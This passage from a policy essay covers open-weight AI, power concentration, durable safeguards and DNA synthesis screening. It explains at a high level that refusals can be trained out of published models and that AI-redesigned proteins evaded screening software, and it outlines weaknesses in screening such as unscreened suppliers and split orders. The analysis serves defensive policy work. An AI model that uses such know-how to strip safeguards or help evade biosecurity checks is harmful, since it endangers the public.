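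China showed how it might do so on 16 October, when its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright bans and 26 restrictions that require a licence. The list was only a draft, but companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), 23 of the 40 concern AI. The technical thresholds for models include training with 10^26 operations, a size of two trillion parameters, which Kimi K3 exceeds, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards.

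The ministry said that foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites, apps and paid connections to a developer's service. If the final rules follow the draft, the main change would be that foreigners might no longer be able to have their own copies of the best Chinese models. They would then depend on services that China could cut off, a power the United States used over its own foreign users in June. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, written that month by Vivek Chilukuri, treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights and considers what it means for countries that want AI of their own.

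Weights that a country has already downloaded would keep working. Rakuten could keep using DeepSeek V3 whatever Beijing decided, whereas customers of a closed model can lose access to it. A supplier of open weights can still withhold the next version, so a country that builds on foreign weights is safe from a sudden shutdown but can fall steadily behind. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. A country with several foreign suppliers is harder to pressure than a country with one, and open weights are currently the cheapest way to have several.

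### Three arguments for distribution

The modern case for distributing AI took shape in 2023, when leading developers began to warn that AI could cause human extinction and some researchers proposed licensing the most capable models. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that, judging by the history of technology, the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

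Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, developed this view in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive, and would concentrate power in ways that could undo gains made since the Enlightenment. He reasons that a developer can't guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, any more than a computer maker can guarantee what people will do with its computers, so a licensing regime would end up restricting the full model to licence holders. Everyone else would get products with limits that the licence holders chose.

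Howard's argument gets stronger as AI gets more powerful. Licensing would be only an expensive nuisance if AI were ordinary software, but if AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, licences would give a few companies an enormous advantage, and governments or criminals would have strong reason to seize or steal their models. Howard would instead release models as open source and regulate what people do with them. He describes the choice as between defending society and "empowering society to defend itself".

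Wide distribution of AI works as a check on power if society can defend itself with the same tools that attackers have. Howard mostly assumes that many well-meaning people with good models will outmatch a few malicious people. That assumption is reasonable for fraud or propaganda, but much less so for a contagious pathogen, because having more defenders would not produce a vaccine in a week.

In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc, which means speeding up the technologies that make defence easier than attack. He argues that places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, tend to develop freer and more decentralised government. The technologies he lists include better ventilation, early detection of disease, secure software and hardware, and tools that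 help people judge whether a claim is true.

Buterin also asked people in nine Twitter polls to choose between delaying highly advanced AI by ten years and letting one group monopolise it. The group was a company, a government or an international body, depending on the poll, and the majority preferred the delay in all nine. Respondents were mostly his followers, so the polls are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. But they show that people who fear concentration of power may accept strong restrictions that apply to everyone.

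Buterin himself proposed legal liability for harm from AI in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025) and, if that proved insufficient, a way to pause AI worldwide. The pause would cut the computing power available for AI by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give humanity time to prepare. Industrial AI chips would need new permission every week, signed by three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work on all chips or none, so nobody could use them to shut down only one country's or company's chips.

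Buterin's design addresses an objection to other chip controls, that whoever issues the permission could switch off a political opponent. But because all three bodies must sign, any one of them could stop most of the world's AI. The design would also do little against misuse by small groups, who could keep running existing models on ordinary computers. Buterin meant it to gain time before something much more dangerous arrives.

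*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, focuses more on economics. It starts from the "resource curse", the observation that states which live on oil money often neglect their people because they don't need a skilled population to tax. Drago and Laine fear that AI could have the same effect everywhere. If AI does most of the work, governments and companies will get their income from AI systems and have less reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them. Workers would also lose the ability to bargain by striking, because they would have no valuable labour to withhold.

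This could happen without anyone planning a coup, through ordinary decisions to cut costs, and even the most benevolent AI company would feel the same pressure. Drago and Laine propose a three-part remedy, which they call averting, diffusing and democratising. Society should use technology to prevent AI catastrophes, so that governments have less excuse to centralise control. Developers should build AI that makes ordinary people more productive and that those people control themselves. Citizens should strengthen democratic institutions before they lose the economic power to do so.

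The three arguments agree that power should be spread widely, but they would spread different things.

| Argument | What it would distribute | What it would still restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Howard | The models, with their weights | Harmful uses of AI |
| Buterin | Defensive technology | Harmful uses and products, through liability, and industrial computing power in an emergency |
| Drago and Laine | Tools that people control and that raise the value of their work | Catastrophic misuse, mainly through technical defences, and abuse of office, through stronger institutions |

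Only Howard's argument depends directly on publishing the most capable models. Someone could accept everything Buterin says about ventilation and secure software and still want to keep a particular model private for a year. Drago and Laine's argument is mostly about who earns money from AI, and a free model doesn't settle that if the people who lose their jobs can't earn anything with it.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

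The debate moved from essays to policy in July 2026, when the release of Kimi K3 led some American officials to consider restricting Chinese open models. An industry letter opposing a ban, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), is dated 24 July. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM, Hugging Face and more than 20 other companies published it, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), and Microsoft's copy from later that month lists 273.

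Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on the company's website. The two documents have more in common than the public dispute suggested.

| Subject | The letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on open weights | Opposes them | Opposes them |
| Access | Small firms, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without training their own | Agrees |
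| Competition | Open weights create rivalry in models, chips, cloud services and applications | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Control by customers | Customers keep their data and can avoid being tied to one provider | Agrees that they gain control |
| Safety research | More people can examine models and develop safeguards | Doubts that this necessarily follows |
| Attack and defence | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Thinks broad access may well help attackers more, above all in biology |
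| Irreversible release | Admits the risk, but rejects prohibition as the answer | Wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| Distillation | Defends it as a normal technique and wants targeted laws against unlawful copying | Also wants targeted measures, and a crackdown on copying at industrial scale |
| Dependence on a few closed providers | Calls them single points of failure | Does not respond directly |

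The letter compares safety research to open-source software development, where many people find flaws and everyone benefits from the fixes. The comparison holds for accidental flaws and hidden loyalties, which honest users want to remove from their own copies, but not for misuse. When volunteers fix a security hole in a web browser, users install the update to protect themselves, but a criminal who has downloaded a model that helps him has no reason to install a version that refuses. The Centre for Future Generations draws the same distinction between open-source software and open weights.

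Amodei proposes to settle the factual disagreement about attack and defence by testing. The letter calls for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". A test showing that a particular model gives attackers a great deal of help could satisfy both sides, but the letter's wording could also mean that nobody should act until an attack has happened. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, acting on test results is clearly better than waiting for an attack.

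He admits that his tests would have to cover the whole world, including China. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too. The tests would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. Like any binding tests, they would centralise enforcement to some extent.

Amodei says that misuse is his second concern. His main fear is that an authoritarian state will build better AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression of its own people. This danger is the same whether or not anyone publishes the weights, and he thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. His argument is also about concentrated power, but it considers only power held by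 an authoritarian state. A lead for the United States would not protect Americans from the abuses that Davidson and colleagues describe, which could happen in a democracy.

Both sides have money at stake. The letter's signatories include companies that sell chips and cloud services, as well as customers of open models such as DoorDash, which told a congressional inquiry about its use of Chinese open models. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei said that protecting American AI companies from competition had never been his goal.

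His opposition to a ban goes against Anthropic's interest, which makes it more credible. His other proposals serve that interest, since chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals and a crackdown on distillation protects its product. Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest closed-model competitors, signed the letter after first abstaining, so a company's business model doesn't reliably predict its position. But the letter committed them to very little, since it includes no call for anyone to publish their best model.

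### Whether open weights disperse power

A free model is of limited use to someone who can't afford to run it. One copy of Kimi K3 takes up about 35 H100 chips, so a university with 350 could run ten copies, and a company with 350,000 could run ten thousand. Both have the same weights, but the company can do a thousand times as much work with them, such as searching for software flaws, writing to voters or planning a campaign. CEPA argues that computing power becomes the deciding factor as models from different countries get closer in quality.

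The company also has better weights. The Atlantic Council noted that in mid-July Kimi K3 ranked fourth in the world on a widely used index, behind Fable 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, which are all closed models. The ranking excludes models the leading companies had not yet released, so their true lead was probably larger. Companies would have to publish a great deal more to change this, because those with the most computing power have the least reason to give away their best models.

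Defenders of open weights can grant all this and reply that a second-best model still limits what a monopolist can do. Suppose that the best model is worth $100 a month to a small firm. With no alternative, the owner can charge up to $100. Now suppose that an open model is worth $80 to the firm and costs $5 to run. The firm can gain $75 by using it, so it will pay no more than $25 for the best one. In general, if the best model is worth *V*₁, the open model is worth *V*₂ and running the open model costs *c*, the highest price the monopolist can charge is

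*V*₁ − *V*₂ + *c*

The same sum limits political pressure. If the owner threatens to cut the firm off, the firm would lose at most the difference in value between the two models, so it can refuse any demand that would cost it more. This protection weakens as the open model falls behind. If the open model were worth only $40, the owner could charge $65.

Prices suggest that this kind of competition is real. A congressional report from November, summarised in Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes the low prices to competition among hosts, since any company with servers can offer a published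 model, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

Open weights protect people much less when those people compete directly with the monopolist. A translation that is 80% as good is still useful, but the opposition's model may be of no use if the ruler's model finds a security hole in the opposition's computers first. Wide distribution is therefore a good defence against high prices, arbitrary refusals and sudden shutdowns, but a much weaker one against a coup by people with a better model and far more chips. Drago and Laine's worry falls between these cases, because a cheap model helps people stay productive only as long as people with AI can do things that AI can't do alone.

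Open weights also reach people who want to concentrate power. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) took the Chinese army's reported choice of Llama, an American model, over Chinese ones as a sign of how far behind China saw itself. That has changed, and China would lose little today if American companies stopped publishing model weights. Smaller dictatorships still benefit, since no provider can cut off a secret police force that runs a published model.

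China supports open weights for its own reasons. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes open weights as a response to China's shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese AI founders think leaves the country about two years behind the United States. Publishing models also gives Chinese chipmakers something to design for. Beijing is moving towards a system where companies would publish basic models freely, submit advanced ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. The published models would give outsiders a useful check on American companies, but the Chinese state would decide how strong that check could become.

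The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees open models as a safeguard against top-down government control of information and services. This is probably the best political argument for open models, since it holds even if they aren't the most capable. A government that wants to stop people from asking AI about a massacre or a corrupt minister needs every available model to refuse, so one uncensored model of average quality, running on someone's own computer, is enough to defeat it. An average model may also be unable to help anyone make a weapon. Much of the political benefit of wide distribution therefore comes from models well below the level at which misuse becomes catastrophic, and restricting only the most dangerous models would preserve that benefit.

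### Irreversible release and safeguards that last

*Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that deleting a published model from the developer's website has no practical effect, because copies remain online. People can also often remove trained refusals after release, because the training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of versions of advanced open models with every safeguard deliberately removed are already available.

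OpenAI delayed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss and trained versions of it to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous an altered copy might become. It concluded that gpt-oss would not be substantially more dangerous than models already available, and released it in August 2025. Hundreds of versions without safeguards followed. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks but presented no comparable tests.

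OpenAI's test was sensible because it examined the model criminals would have, not the one the company meant to publish. But Özcan and colleagues object that it measured danger relative to the models already available. If every developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than those, each release raises the limit for the next, and a series of individually reasonable decisions can end with a model nobody would have approved at the start. A fixed limit, such as a set amount of uplift for a novice, would avoid this drift. Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers of release, under which some weights might go only to verified users.

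The Manhattan Institute proposes that American companies publish capable models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, antitrust law would let the companies cooperate on security. Users could plan around the schedule, and each model would be tested before publication, after which the result could no longer change anything.

A more ambitious solution is to build a model that never learns the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, leaving text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. To filter the data, they flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used another AI model to decide which of these to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

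The filtered models did much worse on proxy questions for biological weapons knowledge, and no worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried at length to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted these attempts more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, because they had no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can still work after a model is published.

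A filtered model could still use dangerous information it is given, for instance by a search engine, so filtering doesn't protect against someone who already has the right documents but needs help understanding them. A larger model may also be able to work out missing facts from the general biology it has learned, and Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger than the models in the experiment. The experiment's questions tested knowledge rather than success in a laboratory. Filtering is even less promising for cyber, because no developer will leave programming out of its training data.

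Filtering also depends on finding the dangerous text among billions of documents, and some of it will slip through. Amodei's reply mentions another possibility, research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and other researchers working with Anthropic, describes an earlier experiment with a method of this kind. The researchers set aside a small part of a model's weights for a chosen subject. During training, text labelled as belonging to that subject could change only those weights, which the researchers then deleted. What the model learned from unlabelled text on the subject tended to be stored in the same weights, so deleting them removed some of what a filter would have missed.

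The method removed one language from a model that had learned two, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, it removed the subject with less damage to the rest of the model than filtering did. Restoring the biology took about seven times as much further training as restoring it after a standard method of making a finished model forget. But these models were far smaller than even those in *Deep Ignorance*, and the experiment used ordinary biology as a substitute for weapons knowledge, which may be harder to separate from useful medicine. Like filtering, the method can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it.

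If modular training works on large models, a developer could publish one version for everyone and keep the complete version for approved researchers. People would own a strong general model that no company or government could take from them, and a vaccine laboratory could still get the biological capabilities it needs. The developer, or a government that supervised it, would still decide which laboratories could use the complete version.

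## Regulating the physical production of biological agents

Even an AI model with full capabilities and no safeguards gives its user only text. Critics of capability restrictions conclude that governments should control the materials, machines and services needed to turn advice into a pathogen, rather than the advice itself.

A check on DNA orders works whichever AI model the customer used, or if they used none. It also affects far fewer people than restricting AI models would, since hundreds of millions of people use AI and few of them ever order DNA. But it protects the public only while laboratory work remains difficult and requires something that a government controls.

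### How much of a barrier laboratory work still is

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. 76 of them could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies to ask for. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

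Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that when so few people succeed, one or two lucky participants can swing the outcome. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

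AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% grew cells to the required standard, against 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Small gains can compound because someone building a virus has to succeed at every step. Raising the success rate of each of three independent steps from 50% to 70% raises the chance of completing all three from one in eight to about one in three. The trial gives little sign of compounding on this scale, since the gain for the whole core sequence, estimated with the same statistical model, is only 1.3.

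How long the barrier will last depends on why people failed. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques. Biologists call such practical skill tacit knowledge, and improving the written advice may do little to supply it. But according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, researchers at SecureBio and RAND who read the participants' transcripts found that the models often gave wrong advice. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, so that part of the barrier could shrink quickly.

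AI already helps novices a great deal with biology work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on virology questions, laboratory planning and biological programming. According to the abstract, which OpenTrain reproduces, those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. About 90% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. Restricting knowledge is therefore becoming a poor way to stop novices, which strengthens the case for controls at the physical stage.

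The trial does not show how much those controls would add, because participants had a stocked laboratory and never had to deal with a supplier. Real attackers would have to obtain everything themselves. But a determined group could take longer than the trial's eight weeks of half-days and could recruit a trained biologist.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, writes that the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. By the time the results were published, better models were available. A trial of mid-2025 models can't show whether Anthropic is right that its September model could meaningfully help people with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

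### How synthesis screening works

Most proposals for physical control start with made-to-order DNA and RNA. A biologist who needs a gene usually sends its sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this as the point where a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material, and therefore the main place to intercept misuse.

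The worry predates modern AI. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, which prompted companies to start looking for ways to prevent misuse. In 2006, somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not checked the buyer properly.

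Synthesis screening usually goes like this:

1. A customer sends the supplier a sequence and asks for the molecule.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
3. The supplier checks who the customer is, which institution they work for and whether they have a plausible use for the order.
4. If either check raises a concern, a member of staff reviews the order and may ask the customer to explain it.
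5. The supplier then fills the order or refuses it, and can report the customer to the authorities.

Human review is necessary because malicious orders are rare. Suppose one order in a million is malicious, and the software flags 95% of dangerous sequences and 1% of harmless ones. A million orders would then produce about 10,000 flags, at most one of them for a malicious order. A supplier that refused every flagged order would mostly obstruct legitimate research, including work on vaccines.

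Gammack, who wrote *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, is an executive at a company that makes synthetic DNA. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and voluntarily follow its common screening protocol. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale. Gammack therefore asks Congress to regulate his own industry, which is unusual for an executive.

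### NSTM-6 and the laws that may follow

In May 2025, President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace a 2024 framework on synthesis screening. The White House issued the new national policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy's requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

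Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework set the threshold at 200 nucleotides at first and was not due to lower it to 50 until October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

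The same buyers must also get their benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. These machines print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no company sees an order. The earlier framework covered only their sale, whereas NSTM-6 also requires the machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The machines may work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions NIST has verified.

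NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by posing as an attacker. Until now, suppliers have largely vouched for their own compliance. Screeners will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

The policy penalises the buyers. A laboratory that violates it can lose its federal funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects federal payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to check what their staff order. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

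The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. It doesn't cover terrorists without federal grants either, so NSTM-6 can stop them only indirectly, if suppliers that want federally funded customers decide to screen everyone. NTI points out that suppliers don't have to do this, and that those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A later administration can also revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on funding.

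Congress could close these gaps. The Senate's bipartisan bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The think tank AEI says the bill would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and would include audits and adversarial tests. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two into a law that also covers resellers, makers of benchtop machines and sales to foreign customers. NTI hopes for a vote early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

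The European Union's proposal goes further than current American policy, and Britain's guidance does less. The table is based on accounts by Mehta and Hopkins, NTI and AEI.

| Measure | Who must comply | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-6 | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding for up to five years | Takes full effect in October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | Every supplier that sells to US customers | Audits and adversarial tests | Before the Senate |
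| EU Biotech Act | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Audits, and penalties of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposal from December 2025, with adoption likely in 2027 |
| UK screening guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | None | In place since October 2024 |

People who disagree about AI restrictions support mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) records that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA companies in signing an open letter for it in June. AI companies give up little by supporting screening, since the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers, but their support shows that few people regard physical controls and AI restrictions as alternatives.

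### Ways around the checks

Screening protects the public only if attackers can't find a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, about 34% of suppliers are in China, which has no national screening policy, though some of the largest Chinese companies belong to the international consortium. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could plausibly cover about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers, but attackers could still try suppliers outside those rules.

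Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA security, aims by 2030 for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose exactly 80% screen and nine in ten of those catch a given dangerous order. A customer who picks a supplier at random then gets the order 28% of the time: 20% by landing on a supplier that doesn't screen, and 8% by landing on one that screens but misses it. A customer who knows which suppliers don't screen gets it every time. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through.

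The calculation also shows why suppliers should report refusals. If a refusal had no consequences, the same customer could try three suppliers at random and have a 63% chance that at least one delivered. If the first refusal leads to a police visit, the customer may not make a second attempt.

Another weakness is that each supplier sees only its own orders. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, worries that someone could divide an order so that no part looks suspicious, and criticises NSTM-6 for leaving the shortest sequences unscreened. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays his comments from an article in *Science*. Monrad and colleagues agree that screening only long orders is no longer enough and are funding work on shorter ones. But shorter sequences match more harmless material by chance, so lowering the threshold also produces more false alarms to review.

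Many benchtop machines already in use have no lock. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, notes in the same article that NSTM-6 applies only to new machines. NSTM-6 encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require it. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines essential to their plan, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on the problem full-time.

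Some attackers would not need to order DNA. Gronvall notes that scientists have many ways to alter genetic material without building it from scratch. Pathogens also exist in nature and in laboratory freezers. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a researcher at an army laboratory who already worked with the bacterium. Screening DNA orders would not have stopped him. Governments need separate controls on who may hold dangerous pathogens, though these work best against outsiders.

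People can also use AI to evade screening. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in *Science* in which researchers used AI to redesign protein sequences. In computer tests, the screening software missed some of the redesigned versions, although the researchers did not show that these versions would be dangerous. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the study appeared.

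This episode partly supports the critics. Suppliers can update their screening software as often as they like, including in response to a newly published model's capabilities, but they have to keep doing so. Monrad and colleagues warn that many current screening methods may be inadequate against AI agents without further fixes, and that screening may one day prove less robust than they had hoped. Their warning deserves attention because they fund this work and have every reason to believe in it.

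### Attacks in weeks, defences in years

If a contagious pathogen gets past every check, society has to stop it from spreading. In his July reply on open weights, Amodei worried that an attack might take weeks and a defence against it years. The anthrax letters illustrate the imbalance even without contagion. According to Hindustan Times, they infected 22 people, but 32,000 took preventive antibiotics and cleaning the postal buildings cost over $200 million.

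Any delay in responding to a contagious disease lets it infect more people. Suppose 100 people have caught a new disease and infections double every five days. There will be 6,400 infections after 30 days and about 410,000 after 60, so health authorities who notice the outbreak a month earlier face one that is 64 times smaller. One way to notice it sooner, without waiting for patients to arrive in hospital, is to sequence the genetic material in sewage and look for unfamiliar sequences that are quickly becoming more common.

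A vaccine alone can't keep up with growth like this. Even if scientists produced one in 100 days, much faster than for COVID-19, infections could double up to 20 times in the meantime, a millionfold increase. If other measures lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, infections would grow only 32-fold before the vaccine arrived.

Masks and clean air can slow an airborne disease before anyone has identified it. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, these measures must prevent more than two thirds of infections for the outbreak to shrink. Ventilation, filters or germ-killing ultraviolet light might prevent half, and masks might prevent 40% of the rest. Each infected person would then infect 0.9 others on average, so the outbreak would die out. For a disease as contagious as measles, which one person can give to a dozen or more others, the measures would have to prevent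 over 90% of infections.

These figures are illustrative, and actual protection would be lower if the filters broke or nobody wore the masks. Clean air also does little against a disease that spreads mainly through food or insects. But such defences weaken Amodei's comparison, which is between an attack and a defence that start at the same moment. A ventilation system that is already running needs no time to respond, although governments need years before an attack to buy protective equipment, set up monitoring and improve millions of buildings.

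Few countries have done this, so attackers still have the advantage in biology. Gronvall wants more money spent on vaccines and hospital preparations, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate. Because these measures also save lives in ordinary epidemics, governments can justify them without agreeing on how likely an AI-assisted attack is.

### Whether physical control also centralises

Synthesis screening centralises enforcement in biology, though it doesn't take AI models away from anyone or remove any AI developer from the market. Under NSTM-6, NIST decides which sequences are dangerous and which screeners are good enough, the FBI learns who has placed a suspicious order, and suppliers hold years of records about their customers' research. If a supplier refuses a biologist's order, the biologist may find it as hard to appeal as a security tester whom Anthropic turns down.

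Secrecy adds to the problem. Critics of the June order against Fable wanted published criteria and reasons, but a supplier that explains exactly why it flagged a purchase teaches attackers how to avoid being flagged. Monrad and colleagues want policies to preserve some uncertainty for this reason. Independent auditors with access to the full rules could check for abuse without publishing everything, though the public would then have to trust them.

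Screening could also reduce the number of DNA suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules may entrench large companies, which can afford compliance more easily. They recommend a bigger market for outside screening services, so that small suppliers can buy the checks instead of building their own systems. But nearly all such services are American. If most of the world's suppliers used them, information about laboratories everywhere would pass through companies in one country.

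Some of this is avoidable. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the start-up Radical Numerics says its AI model can recognise both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. If that works, a benchtop machine could check a sequence without researchers having to send their unpublished work to anyone. The machine would still need updates, and it couldn't report a refused job to the police while offline.

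A DNA synthesis machine that needs authorisation resembles the computer chips that would stop working without regular permission. People who fear one could consistently fear the other, but the chips are far more dangerous as an instrument of political control. Switching off every DNA synthesis machine in a country would damage its medicine and biotechnology, while switching off its AI chips could also disable newspapers, courts and opposition campaigns. Controls on physical production therefore give officials narrower power, which is the best reason to prefer them where they are enough.

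### The nuclear comparison

The most ambitious plan for controlling a weapon through its materials dates from March 1946. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and advisers led by David Lilienthal, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a world authority for atomic energy that would own the uranium mines and run every plant that could produce material for a bomb. Countries would keep only the safer activities, such as research with small amounts of material.

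The advisers did not think inspections alone would work, because if every country could enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to judge each government's intentions. If only the authority could run enrichment plants, an inspector who found one in national hands would know at once that the country had broken the rules. The plan therefore needed less surveillance than a system of inspections, but it required an international monopoly.

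The United States presented a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946, with punishments that no country could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The later system leaves nuclear plants in national hands and relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also lets five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons while other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to acquire any. Physical control has limited the spread of nuclear weapons but left power unequally distributed.

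Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nonproliferation can work for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is a bottleneck that knowledge does not remove, but they see nothing comparable in AI. Their argument is a good reason to look for control points outside the model, but it does not show that biology offers one as strong as uranium.

Nuclear inspectors can check for missing material by comparing how much enters a plant, how much stays there and how much leaves, and a bomb needs kilograms of it. This method works less well for pathogens because they reproduce, so a missing sample too small to weigh can be grown into a large stock. Enrichment plants are also large and have few civilian uses, while thousands of universities, hospitals and companies handle DNA every day. Synthetic DNA is therefore a weaker chokepoint than uranium, but it still offers some control because most customers currently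 depend on suppliers who can see what they order.

### When production becomes too easy to control

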